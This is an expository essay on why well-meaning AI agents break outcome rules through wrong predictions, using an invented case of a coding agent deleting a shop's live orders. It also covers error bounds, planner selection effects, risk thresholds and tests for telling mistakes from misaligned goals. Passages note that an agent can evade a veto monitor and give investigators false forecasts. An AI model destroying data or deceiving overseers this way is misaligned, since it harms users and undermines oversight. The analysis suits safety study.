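# Wrong predictions about consequences as a cause of rule violations by well-intentioned agents

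## Rules about outcomes and the predictions they depend on

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions, carries them out and observes the results. People usually give such an agent a task and some rules about what must not happen along the way. The agent can accept a rule, rank it above the task, and still break it because it wrongly predicted the result of its action. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace this problem to incomplete models. Any model of a complex setting leaves something out, whether people write it by hand or a machine learns it, so an agent that acts on the model can cause harm the model did not predict.

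The following example is invented, but agents have destroyed real data in similar ways. A small company runs its online furniture shop on one server. It uses a language-model agent for coding, in which a large language model chooses commands, the computer runs them, and the model sees the output. The company's rule is that the agent must never lose production data, meaning the live records of orders, customers and payments. When the disk is nearly full, an engineer asks the agent to make room. The agent finds a folder named "orders_copy", assumes it is a copy of the live orders, and deletes it, which destroys the live orders themselves.

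### From the rule to the deed

Before deleting anything, the agent interprets what the rule forbids, including which files count as production data. It estimates which machine it is on, what the folder holds, and what else uses the folder. From those estimates, it predicts what the delete command would do. It sees no loss of production data in the predicted result, concludes that the rule allows the command, and runs it.

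*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes much the same sequence for agents that rely on learned predictions. It adds a last stage, feedback, because what an agent records after acting shapes its later decisions. One neural network may perform several of these stages, but each stage depends on the one before it, so a mistake at one passes to the next. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model then predicts a clear path, its planner picks that path, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. A rule against collisions would not have helped, because the model predicted no collision on that path.

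The same loss could have happened in the furniture shop without a wrong prediction. The agent might have misread the instruction, taking "production data" to mean only the main database. It would then have foreseen exactly which files would vanish and seen no conflict with the rule. Or it might have had a misaligned goal, meaning an aim or a weighting of aims that leads an agent to accept the forbidden outcome while correctly foreseeing it. For example, an agent that values free disk space above order records would delete the folder knowing what was in it.

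A misprediction is different: it is a false expectation about what will follow from an action, and it can arise from three errors.

- **State error:** a false belief about how things are now. The folder began as a copy, but last month an engineer switched the shop over to it, and since then it has held the only current orders.
- **Effect error:** a false belief about what an action does. The folder really is a copy, but the operating system also displays the live disk inside it, as if that disk were a subfolder. The agent has seen this and expects the deletion to stop at the boundary. The command carries on across it.
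- **Error about others:** a false expectation about what another driver, person or program will do. The folder is a copy and the deletion stays inside it, but every hour a synchronisation program makes the live folder match the copy. The agent expected that program to ignore missing files. It deletes them from the live folder too.

"Belief" here means only the information in the program that its choice depends on. In each of these cases the agent is well-intentioned only in the sense that it would not have acted as it did if it had foreseen the forbidden outcome. The borders between the errors are not sharp. If the agent had never noticed the live disk inside the folder, the same command with the same result would count as a state error. The distinction still matters for repair, because a closer look at the folder would have revealed the state error but not what the synchronisation program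 does on the hour.

Wang and colleagues similarly separate errors in the state, the predicted dynamics and the objective from errors in carrying out a plan. They warn against blaming a collision on the predictive model when that model was adequate and the fault lay elsewhere. The damage alone seldom shows what caused it. An empty folder looks the same whichever error led the agent to empty it, and it would look the same if the agent had a misaligned goal, so distinguishing an error from a misaligned goal requires tests designed for that purpose.

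### Outcome rules and action rules

The company's rule is an outcome rule, meaning that it forbids causing a certain result by any action. An action rule, such as "Do not run the delete command", forbids or requires a recognisable act, whatever its consequences.

A program can apply the action rule by comparing each proposed command with a list of forbidden ones, without predicting what the command would do. It cannot apply the outcome rule this way, because whether the orders are lost depends on what happens after the command runs, and the same command on the same folder may have been harmless a month earlier. When choosing, the agent can only check its forecast against the rule. If the forecast is wrong, the agent can apply the rule faithfully and still get the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner that finds no violations inside its model may still be unsafe if the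 model omits the relevant event.

People still write outcome rules because lists of forbidden acts are incomplete. An agent that never uses the delete command can still lose the orders by overwriting them, moving them to a disk that someone later wipes, or running a clean-up script that contains the delete command. The outcome rule covers every way of losing the orders, including ways nobody thought of, but the company then depends on the agent to predict which actions would lose them.

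An agent still needs some knowledge to follow an action rule. The rule "never run the delete command on the production server" requires no forecast, but the agent must know which server it is on. If it makes a state error about the server, it can break the action rule as easily as the outcome rule. Recognising the act can also be hard, as the clean-up script shows. Many practical rules combine an act with a condition on the present. To follow "Do not delete a file that has no backup", the agent must find out whether a backup exists, but it need not predict everything the deletion will cause.

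### World models, explicit and implicit

An agent's world model, whether learned or built in, predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. The rules of chess give a chess program a nearly perfect world model. Nobody can write down the rules of a company's server, let alone a street, so agents there use approximate models. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, compares these to meteorologists' mathematical models, which capture what matters for forecasting the weather and leave out the rest.

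Zhu distinguishes a world model from a policy, the part of an agent that selects actions. A policy gives the probability of an action $a_t$ given the agent's task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of what it has seen and done, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. A forward model gives the probability of the next state given the present state and an action, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. An outcome rule concerns this second probability. An agent may have an excellent policy for freeing disk space but predict poorly how its commands will affect other people's files.

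Some agents plan with an explicit world model. They generate candidate actions, use the model to predict the consequences of each, reject those whose predicted consequences break a rule, and take the best of the rest. Engineers can log the predictions and compare them with what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes the world model as a Python program, so a person can read it line by line.

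An explicit model can still lack information the agent needs to choose safely. Wang and colleagues observe that two situations may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a way that matters for safety. On the shop's server, for example, deleting a live folder frees as much space as deleting a spare copy of the same size, so a model trained only to predict free space could do so without distinguishing them.

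Language-model agents often have no separate component for predicting consequences. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles its prompts, calls its tools and returns the results. The agent's expectations about the world are implicit in the language model, and Zhu explains how training could put them there. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, much of which describes actions and their results. Predicting the output that follows a command trains the model to forecast effects, and predicting the command itself trains it to choose actions. The same training objective serves both purposes, and the agent may issue a command without ever stating a forecast that anyone could check.

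Developers can make an agent spell out its predictions. WebDreamer, another system in van Duijn and colleagues' book, works on websites. A language model proposes several actions, drops the unnecessary ones, simulates the result of each remaining one and scores the simulated results. The agent then performs the best-scoring action on the real site and repeats the process from the page it actually gets. On live websites, this brought relative gains in task success of 42% and 24% over agents that act without simulating. These figures don't measure obedience to rules, and the simulated pages can be as wrong as any other output of a language model.

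Does an agent that merely reacts, with no simulation step, have a world model at all? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions it must. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that stay fixed. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The proof offers the agent either-or goals. Its choice between two alternatives carries information about which has the better chance of success, and from enough such choices an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the true probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. The error obeys

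$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent that handles longer chains of sub-goals must have a more accurate world model, even if nobody built one into it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity (2026)* extends this result to agents that see only part of the state, which is closer to the situation of an agent working on a server.

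The guarantee is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 7.5 percentage points for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition that happens once in a thousand times, it is about half a percentage point, nearly five times the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that falls short of perfection, or handles only goals of limited length, may not need to learn some improbable transitions. Many outcome rules exist to prevent improbable events. If deleting a folder with "copy" in its name destroys live data once in a thousand times, a generally capable agent may never have learned that this can happen.

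### Asimov's amendment and the first formal treatment

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround", is an outcome rule. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In *The Naked Sun*, first published in a magazine in 1956, Asimov's detective Elijah Baley objects that robots could break the Law unknowingly. He restates it to forbid a robot only those acts that, "to its knowledge", would harm a human being, and only those failures to act by which it "knowingly" lets one come to harm. A robot might obey an order to put something in a person's food without knowing that it is poison, or a murderer might divide the work among several robots so that none could recognise where its own part led. Under Baley's wording, the robot that adds the poison has kept the Law, even though the person is still poisoned. Clarke (1993),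 in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and identified a general difficulty behind many of the robots' dilemmas, which is that the probabilities used in their decisions are mostly estimates based on human or robot judgement.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, recast Asimov's concern as a problem for planning software. In one of their opening examples, a software robot told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up to tape. Their remedy is a constraint called "dont-disturb". Given a condition $C$, any instance of $C$ that is true at the start must remain true after every action in the plan. In the disk example, $C$ is that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks every listed effect of that action against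 every constraint. Deleting a file violates $C$ unless a tape copy exists, so the planner must archive the file first or leave the deletion out. The constraint outranks the user's order, so the agent should refuse if only a forbidden deletion would free the space. The guarantee holds only if the planner's information is right, and Weld and Etzioni stated their assumptions. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, which excludes state errors. Its actions have completely predictable effects, which excludes effect errors. It is the sole cause of change, which excludes errors about others. They considered the most important open question to be how to weaken "the assumptions of a static world and complete information".

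## How accurate predictions must be for a rule to hold

An agent on a real server has neither the complete information nor the perfectly predictable actions that Weld and Etzioni assumed, so it can only estimate the chance that a plan will break its rule. That estimate may be wrong, and the size of its error depends on the error in each predicted step and on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent predicts.

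### How errors add up over a plan

Total variation is a standard measure of the gap between a prediction and the truth. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the true distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the model's prediction, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat{P}) = \max_{A}\,\bigl|P(A \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(A \mid s,a)\bigr|$$

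where $A$ can be any set of next states. Suppose a command either deletes a live file or does nothing. If the model puts the chance of deletion at 1% and the true chance is 1.2%, the total variation is 0.002.

Suppose a plan has $H$ steps, and the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action the plan might involve. To see how the errors combine, we can compare runs that mix reality with the model. In run $k$, the first $k$ steps happen in the real world and the model generates the rest. Let $q_k$ be the chance that run $k$ breaks the rule. Then $q_0$ is the predicted chance, because the model generates every step of run 0, and $q_H$ is the true chance, because every step of run $H$ is real.

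Runs $k-1$ and $k$ differ only at step $k$. Both arrive there through real steps, so they reach each state with the same probability, and the model generates everything afterwards in both. Let $v(s')$ be the chance of a violation by the end of the plan if step $k$ leads to state $s'$, with $v(s')=1$ if the violation has already happened. From a given state $s$, the two runs' chances of a violation differ by

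$$\sum_{s'} \bigl[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]\,v(s')$$

Since $v$ lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when $v$ is 1 wherever the true probability exceeds the predicted one and 0 elsewhere. In that case it equals the total variation, so it can never exceed $\varepsilon$. Going from run 0 to run $H$ takes $H$ such changes, which gives

$$p_{\text{true}} \le p_{\text{predicted}} + H\varepsilon$$

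With a predicted chance of 1%, $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $H = 50$, the right-hand side is $0.01 + 50 \times 0.002 = 0.11$. So even if the model is never off by more than 0.2 percentage points per step, the risk could be as high as 11%. Lowering this bound to 2% would require reducing the maximum error per step to a tenth of that, or 0.02 percentage points.

In the worst case, the true chance approaches 11%, but only if the model underestimates the danger at nearly every step, for instance by omitting a 0.2% chance of destroying live data from its prediction for each of the 50 commands. Errors about harmless details, such as the time stamp on a log file, count towards $\varepsilon$ without affecting whether the rule holds. The model can also overestimate the true chance by up to $H\varepsilon$, and the agent then refuses commands that would have been safe.

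The calculation also assumes that the agent knows the state it starts in. An error about the starting state adds its own total variation, $\varepsilon_0$, to the right-hand side. In the furniture shop, the agent was certain that the folder was a copy, but the folder actually held the live orders. The agent gave the true state zero probability, so $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ and the bound guarantees nothing, however well the agent understands the delete command.

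The error bound $\varepsilon$ has to hold in every state the plan might reach. Engineers more often measure a model's average error on test data, and a model with a low average error can still make a few very large errors. Whether an agent encounters those errors depends on how it chooses its plans.

### Why choosing the best plan makes errors worse

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 50 would break the rule. Its predictor flags 45 of the 50 and raises no false alarms, so its risk recall, the share of truly risky cases it flags, is 90%. The planner discards the 45 flagged plans and keeps 955, five of which are unsafe. If it chose among these 955 at random, it would break the rule about 0.5% of the time.

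But planners take the plan with the highest score instead of choosing at random. If the five unsafe plans are shortcuts that score higher than any safe plan, the planner picks one of them every time. The violation rate is then 100% instead of 0.5%, with the same predictor.

Forbidden shortcuts often score well, because a rule is most needed where breaking it would save effort. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that minimises travel time, for which the best plan is to drive fast through puddles, splashing pedestrians. In the furniture shop, the live orders may be the largest folder on the disk, in which case deleting them would free the most space.

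Even high recall may not prevent a violation, because one missed unsafe plan can be enough to cause it. If the predictor misses each of the 50 unsafe plans independently, it misses at least one 99.5% of the time at 90% recall and about 40% of the time at 99% recall. Searching more plans can undo this improvement. If 500 of 10,000 plans are unsafe, a predictor with 99% recall misses at least one of them over 99% of the time.

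The example is extreme. If a plan's score had nothing to do with its safety, the rate would fall back to 0.5%, and if the shortcuts scored badly, the planner would never choose one. But predicted scores also contain errors, and choosing the highest-scoring plan favours those whose results the model overrates. Some planners allow for this by lowering the scores of plans the model is uncertain about. The $H\varepsilon$ bound still covers the chosen plan if $\varepsilon$ holds everywhere, but a low average error is not enough, because the search may select the plans where the error is larger.

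### Effects that a model cannot represent

A predictor cannot flag an effect that its model cannot represent. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may lack the knowledge it needs. Designers struggle to anticipate every side effect, the agent may work in places unlike those where they tested it, and people's preferences are hard to write down and vary between cultures. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it up. The problem was discovered only after the product was in use in Asia.

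They argue that such failures need not mean the agent has the wrong values. When self-driving cars in Boston met seagulls that would not move, the cars stopped and waited. Their rule against hitting obstacles was what their users wanted, but they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. Engineers later added it. This error about how others would react was harmless and made the cars too cautious, but missing knowledge can just as easily make a harmful action look safe.

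Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, examined this problem for planners that describe the world as a list of facts that actions can change. In one of their examples, a robot truck driving to a factory leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. If the list includes which squares have oil, the planner can foresee the obstruction and clean up a few squares. Without those facts, it never predicts any oil, and nobody can directly tell it to avoid leaving oil because it has no term for it.

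They distinguish six situations in which a plan may have unwanted effects. Four concern the person who sets the goal, who may overlook an effect, misunderstand the model's terms, not know which terms exist, or expect the planner to have common sense. In another, the model has no term for the effect, as in the oil example. In the last, fifth on their list, the model can express the effect but wrongly treats it as impossible, so the planner may cause it even if the person made avoiding it part of the goal. This is the clearest case of a well-intentioned agent failing, since a more carefully written goal would not have prevented it.

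Missing facts also make measured accuracy misleading. Engineers can compute $\varepsilon$ only over what the model represents. If a model predicts only free disk space, $\varepsilon$ could be zero even though the plan deletes the orders. Klassen and colleagues therefore recommend that models learn more of an action's effects than the task requires. They also point to planners that offer a person several plans. The person may know about an effect missing from the model and choose a plan that avoids it, though this takes human effort that isn't always available.

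### How much risk a prohibition can allow

Even an agent that knew every probability exactly would need to decide how much risk to accept. The rule "Never lose production data" sets no probability of loss above which the agent must refuse a command. Philosophers have found the same problem in absolute moral prohibitions, which no benefit can outweigh. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considered the possible policies for handling such risks and found fault with each.

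A prohibition on any chance of a violation would rule out almost every action, since almost every action has some tiny chance of causing harm, while a prohibition that applies only when a violation is certain would almost never apply. A threshold between these extremes, such as a 1% limit on the risk of each action, still allows risk to accumulate over many actions. If an agent runs 100 commands, each with an independent 1% chance of losing the data, every command is within the limit, but the chance of losing the data at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

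Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pressed this objection with a case about two skiers. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, each skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. The marksman may kill someone who means to murder, but never someone who is endangering others unknowingly, and cannot tell which kind of skier these are. Suppose the rule permits shooting as long as the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and each skier has an independent chance $p$ of 4% of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is $2p - p^2$, or 7.84%, so shooting both exceeds the threshold.

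If a threshold applies to each shot separately, what it permits depends on whether the same risk is taken in one act or several. Suppose the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. That shot has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it, but it allows two separate shots with the same combined risk. It also should not matter whether an agent deletes 100 folders with one command or with 100.

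In reply, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) proposed applying the threshold to each potential victim in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer showed that under a limit of 10% per person, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier may, however, end the same war by destroying one of ten cities at random and killing a million civilians, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

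In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a different solution for AI systems. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how seriously it violates a duty, then calculates each action's expected violation by weighting these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities. It rounds the result to the nearest multiple of a unit that depends on the context. The agent prefers the action with the smallest rounded violation and breaks ties by comparing ordinary benefits and drawbacks.

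For example, suppose losing one customer's records counts as a violation of 1 and the rounding unit is 0.1. A command with a 2% chance of losing one customer's records has an expected violation of 0.02, which rounds to zero, so the agent may run it if the benefit is large enough. A command with a 2% chance of losing 1,000 customers' records has an expected violation of 20, so the agent refuses it if some alternative has a smaller rounded expected violation.

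Rounding the expectation works better than ignoring small probabilities. In an earlier thesis, *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) imagined two commanders who must not kill civilians and who ignore any possibility less likely than 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If the first missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people, so that commander calls off the test. The second could hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, with a 0.2% chance of each. Both possibilities fall below the threshold, so the second commander ignores them and fires. Expected violations are nearly the same in the two cases, so a rule based on them would normally treat the commanders alike.

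Barrington accepts an odd consequence of rounding small risks to zero. A man named Ronnie aims a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger would kill her but save many other people. Otherwise it would only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie should pull the trigger, provided enough lives depend on it. Yet if he knew whether the loaded chamber was in line, he should refuse either way, because he would be facing either a certain killing or a pointless fright. So he would lose his permission to act if he had a better forecast.

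Rounding each action separately also permits large risks that are split across many actions. One hundred commands with an expected violation of 0.02 each round to zero, though together they carry an expected loss of two customers' records. Barrington replies in a footnote that the rounding should account for risk the agent has already taken, for instance by using a finer unit after the first risky act.

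Huemer had already argued against keeping such a tally. Suppose courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the permitted limit. Over millions of trials, the total risk would still pass the limit, and courts would have to stop convicting people. If each juror kept a separate tally instead, the standard of proof would depend on who had served before. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent faces the same choice. If each copy has its own tally, total risk grows with the number of copies, but if they share one, they all eventually have to stop.

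Barrington's reply works best for a job with a known length and an agreed risk budget that a person can renew after checking the results. It does not settle where the limit should be for open-ended work. It also requires very accurate forecasts. If the budget is 5% and the job takes 10,000 commands, the average command can carry a risk of only five in a million. A model with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ could be wrong about a single command's risk by 400 times that amount.

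Barrington suggests building such an agent from two parts, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risk. The maximiser would learn not to propose actions the vetoer blocks. But by the same process, it could learn to propose profitable actions whose risks the vetoer misses, which is another instance of the selection effect.

Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. He gives a violation a large but finite weight $W$, so a probability $p$ of a violation counts as $p \times W$. Risks then add up sensibly across actions, but a big enough benefit can justify breaking the rule. An agent can follow an action rule without this calculation when it can recognise the forbidden act.

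### What capable agents must have learned

An agent that does well at many tasks presumably predicts well too, and several theorems support this. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model covers what happens after an outside change as well as which events normally occur together. In the proof, an observer exposes the agent to different mixtures of changes and records the proportions at which its best decision switches. With enough of these switching points, the observer can work out the causes and their probabilities. If the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible by a small amount $\delta$, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing.

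The theorem covers only facts that influence the agent's score, and the loss of the orders may not be one of them. Even if it were, a rare loss would have little effect on the expected score. An event that takes away 10 points and happens once in 10,000 times lowers the expected score by 0.001, so an agent could ignore it and still score very close to the best possible. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its score by changing the environment, so it gives no assurance about effect errors.

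The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. Its error bound tightens as an agent handles longer chains of sub-goals. For an action with two equally likely results, consider an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. It would have to handle chains of about 139,000 sub-goals for the theorem to guarantee an error of at most 0.002, the accuracy in the 50-step example. The requirement can be stricter with more than two possible results, because the theorem bounds the error in each probability separately and total variation adds these errors up.

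Rare events require long chains even for a rough estimate. To guarantee an estimate within 50% of the true value, the same agent would need chains of about 8,900 sub-goals for an event that happens once in a thousand times, and about 8.9 million for one that happens once in a million. Real agents may know much more than the theorem guarantees. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they measured the average error over all transitions, and an error on a single rare, forbidden transition has little effect on that average.

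The paper also proves that the theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows that their choices contain this information, but not that they use it to plan. An observer might be able to work out from an agent's behaviour across thousands of tasks that a certain deletion destroys live data, and the agent might still run that deletion without making any prediction.

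*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that the guarantee is even weaker in two realistic settings. If an agent chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, the estimate recovered from its behaviour is less accurate, because the agent can mix several strategies without learning exactly which is best. If an agent sees only part of the state, it may not need the true probabilities even to act as well as possible. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, the probabilities don't affect its best choices, so an observer cannot recover them from its behaviour.

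## How to tell a wrong prediction from a wrong goal

After the furniture shop loses its orders, its engineers have to decide what to fix. If the agent mistook the live folder for a copy, the engineers can label folders more clearly or make the agent inspect them before deleting anything. If the agent values disk space above the orders, better information will not stop it and may help it find more to delete.

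The distinction rests on a counterfactual. A violation came from misprediction if the same agent, with a correct forecast and unchanged aims, would have acted otherwise. Suppose that deleting the folder is worth $b$ to the agent, that it puts the chance of losing the orders at $q$, and that it counts this loss as $w$. It deletes the folder when $b > qw$. If a correct forecast would have put the chance at $p$, the violation came from misprediction when

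$$qw < b < pw$$

An agent with $b = 10$ and $w = 1{,}000$ is sure the folder is a copy, so $q = 0$ and it deletes the folder. The folder actually holds the live orders, so $p = 1$. With that forecast, the agent would have weighed a gain of 10 against a loss of 1,000 and left the folder alone. If $w$ were only 5, the agent would have deleted the folder with either forecast, so the cause would be a misaligned goal, even if the agent had also mistaken the folder for a copy.

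*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the agent knew. It defines misalignment as knowingly going against the user's intent, and a mistake as causing harm without realising it. The two approaches differ on an agent that wrongly believes the folder is a copy but would not have cared if it had known the truth. The post's definition counts this as a mistake, even though correcting the agent's belief would not have saved the orders.

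### Intending a result and accepting it

Formal accounts of intention use a different counterfactual, which keeps the agent's beliefs as they are and changes what its action can affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its "epistemic state", which consists of the probabilities it gives to different causal models of the world and the utility it gives to each outcome. Roughly, the agent intends to affect an outcome $O$ by an action $a$ if it would not have done $a$ had $a$ made no difference to $O$. In symbols,

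$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a' \text{ with } O \leftarrow o_a)\bigr]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from $a$. The right side is the utility the agent would expect from an alternative $a'$ if $O$ still had the value $o_a$ that $a$ would have given it. If some alternative would then be at least as good as $a$, the agent did $a$ to affect $O$. When an agent has several reasons, $O$ can be part of a larger set of outcomes, but the set must contain no unnecessary ones. To intend a particular value of $O$, the agent must also consider that value possible and rank no other possible value above it. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

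Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this definition. An agent following a policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ would be just as good once those outcomes were guaranteed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\bigl[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\bigr]$$

The subscript means that $Y$ takes the values $\pi$ would produce, but only in the circumstances $W$, and both $Y$ and $W$ must be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues show why the circumstances matter with the example of a video app whose goal is to keep its user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the app but one it can't influence. On the earlier definition, the app intends the user to watch only in that case. They restrict intention to circumstances in which the agent's choice makes a difference.

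Neither definition identifies misaligned goals. Suppose the shop's agent knows the orders are live but gives 10 points to free space and none to the orders. Leaving the folder alone scores 0. If the orders were certain to vanish anyway, leaving the folder alone would still score 0, so the agent did not intend to lose them. If the space were certain to become free anyway, leaving the folder alone would score 10, so the agent did intend to free the space. Ward and colleagues give the human example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend that loss by their definition, though some legal definitions of "indirect intent" would include it as an almost certain side effect. The agent and Bob both foresaw a harm and accepted it, so both count here as having a misaligned goal.

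A false belief can also hide a bad aim. In a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which both papers discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. But knowing that it was his uncle would have given him no reason to brake, so he was not well-intentioned.

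### Why conduct alone leaves both explanations open

The engineers can infer from a single deletion only that $qw$, the probability the agent assigned to a loss times the weight it gave that loss, was less than 10. An agent that assigns a 0.1% chance to a loss it counts as 1,000 will delete the folder, and so will an agent that is certain of a loss it counts as 5. The engineers can't separate the belief from the weight by watching either agent repeat the same choice.

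*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can learn this way. The agent has a causal world model and chooses the action that the model predicts will bring the highest expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer sees the situations, the actions and the results, including the utility, but not the model. The paper first assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every available action in the environment where the observer watches it.

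In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers. Whichever treatment they receive, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients recover under treatment 1 and half of them under treatment 0. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. The earlier data do not show how the other 60% would respond, because hidden causes may affect both blood pressure and recovery. Treatment 1 might therefore cure 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 might cure 20% to 80%.

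Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the earlier data exactly. In one, patients on the second drug recover 80% of the time under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. In the other, they recover 40% of the time under treatment 1 and 80% under treatment 0. Agents with these two models would behave identically until the second drug arrived, then choose opposite treatments.

The general result gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action $d^*$ after a variable takes the fixed value $z$. In the simplest case, where success is all or nothing and the agent has no other information, there must be another action $d$ for which

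$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) - \bigl[P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\bigr] > 0$$

The first term is the lowest success rate that $d$ could have, and the bracket is the highest that $d^*$ could have. The difference is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ for one treatment and $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ for the other, so the observer can rule out neither. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out anything from its past behaviour.

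The same gap limits what an observer can infer about the harm an agent foresaw. Bellot and colleagues count a treatment as harming a patient who would have done better under the alternative. In the example, 60% of all patients recover under treatment 1 and 40% under treatment 0. These rates are consistent with an agent choosing treatment 1 in the belief that it harms nobody, because everyone who would recover under treatment 0 would also recover under treatment 1. They are equally consistent with the belief that it harms 40% of patients, because no patient would recover under both treatments.

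All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's aim. If the agent has learned to pursue a proxy for recovery that the observer knows nothing about, the observer again can't rule anything out from the agent's behaviour. If the proxy registers success in at least 90% of cases where a patient recovers, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$.

Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct an agent's causal model from its choices if the observer knows how those choices are scored and can expose the agent to many different changes. The shop's engineers have only the log of one deletion, so they can't rely on this result.

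### Five tests and their weaknesses

To tell a wrong prediction from a wrong goal, an investigator has to change the agent's beliefs or its goals while holding the other fixed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies of misalignment do too little of this, and so draw stronger conclusions from a model's behaviour than the evidence supports.

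Engineers can apply the counterfactual definition directly by correcting the agent's belief and rerunning it. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson found that such edits were by far their most effective way to check an explanation, but warned that it is hard to know what an edit has changed. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. GPT-4 may have learned from the added sentence what the instructions were for. Or it may have known already, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a note in the shop's folder saying that the folder holds live orders could correct the agent's belief or remind it that orders matter. As a control, the engineers could put a note about live orders in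 a different folder. If the agent still deletes "orders_copy", a reminder alone is not enough to stop it. To rerun the agent, the engineers also need a copy of the server as it was before the deletion, which is hard to get if the agent was using live outside services.

An investigator can instead require a forecast before each command. But many language-model agents act without stating a forecast, so the request may create the belief it was meant to measure. An agent can also infer from the request that somebody is worried about the answer, and one with a misaligned goal could give a false forecast.

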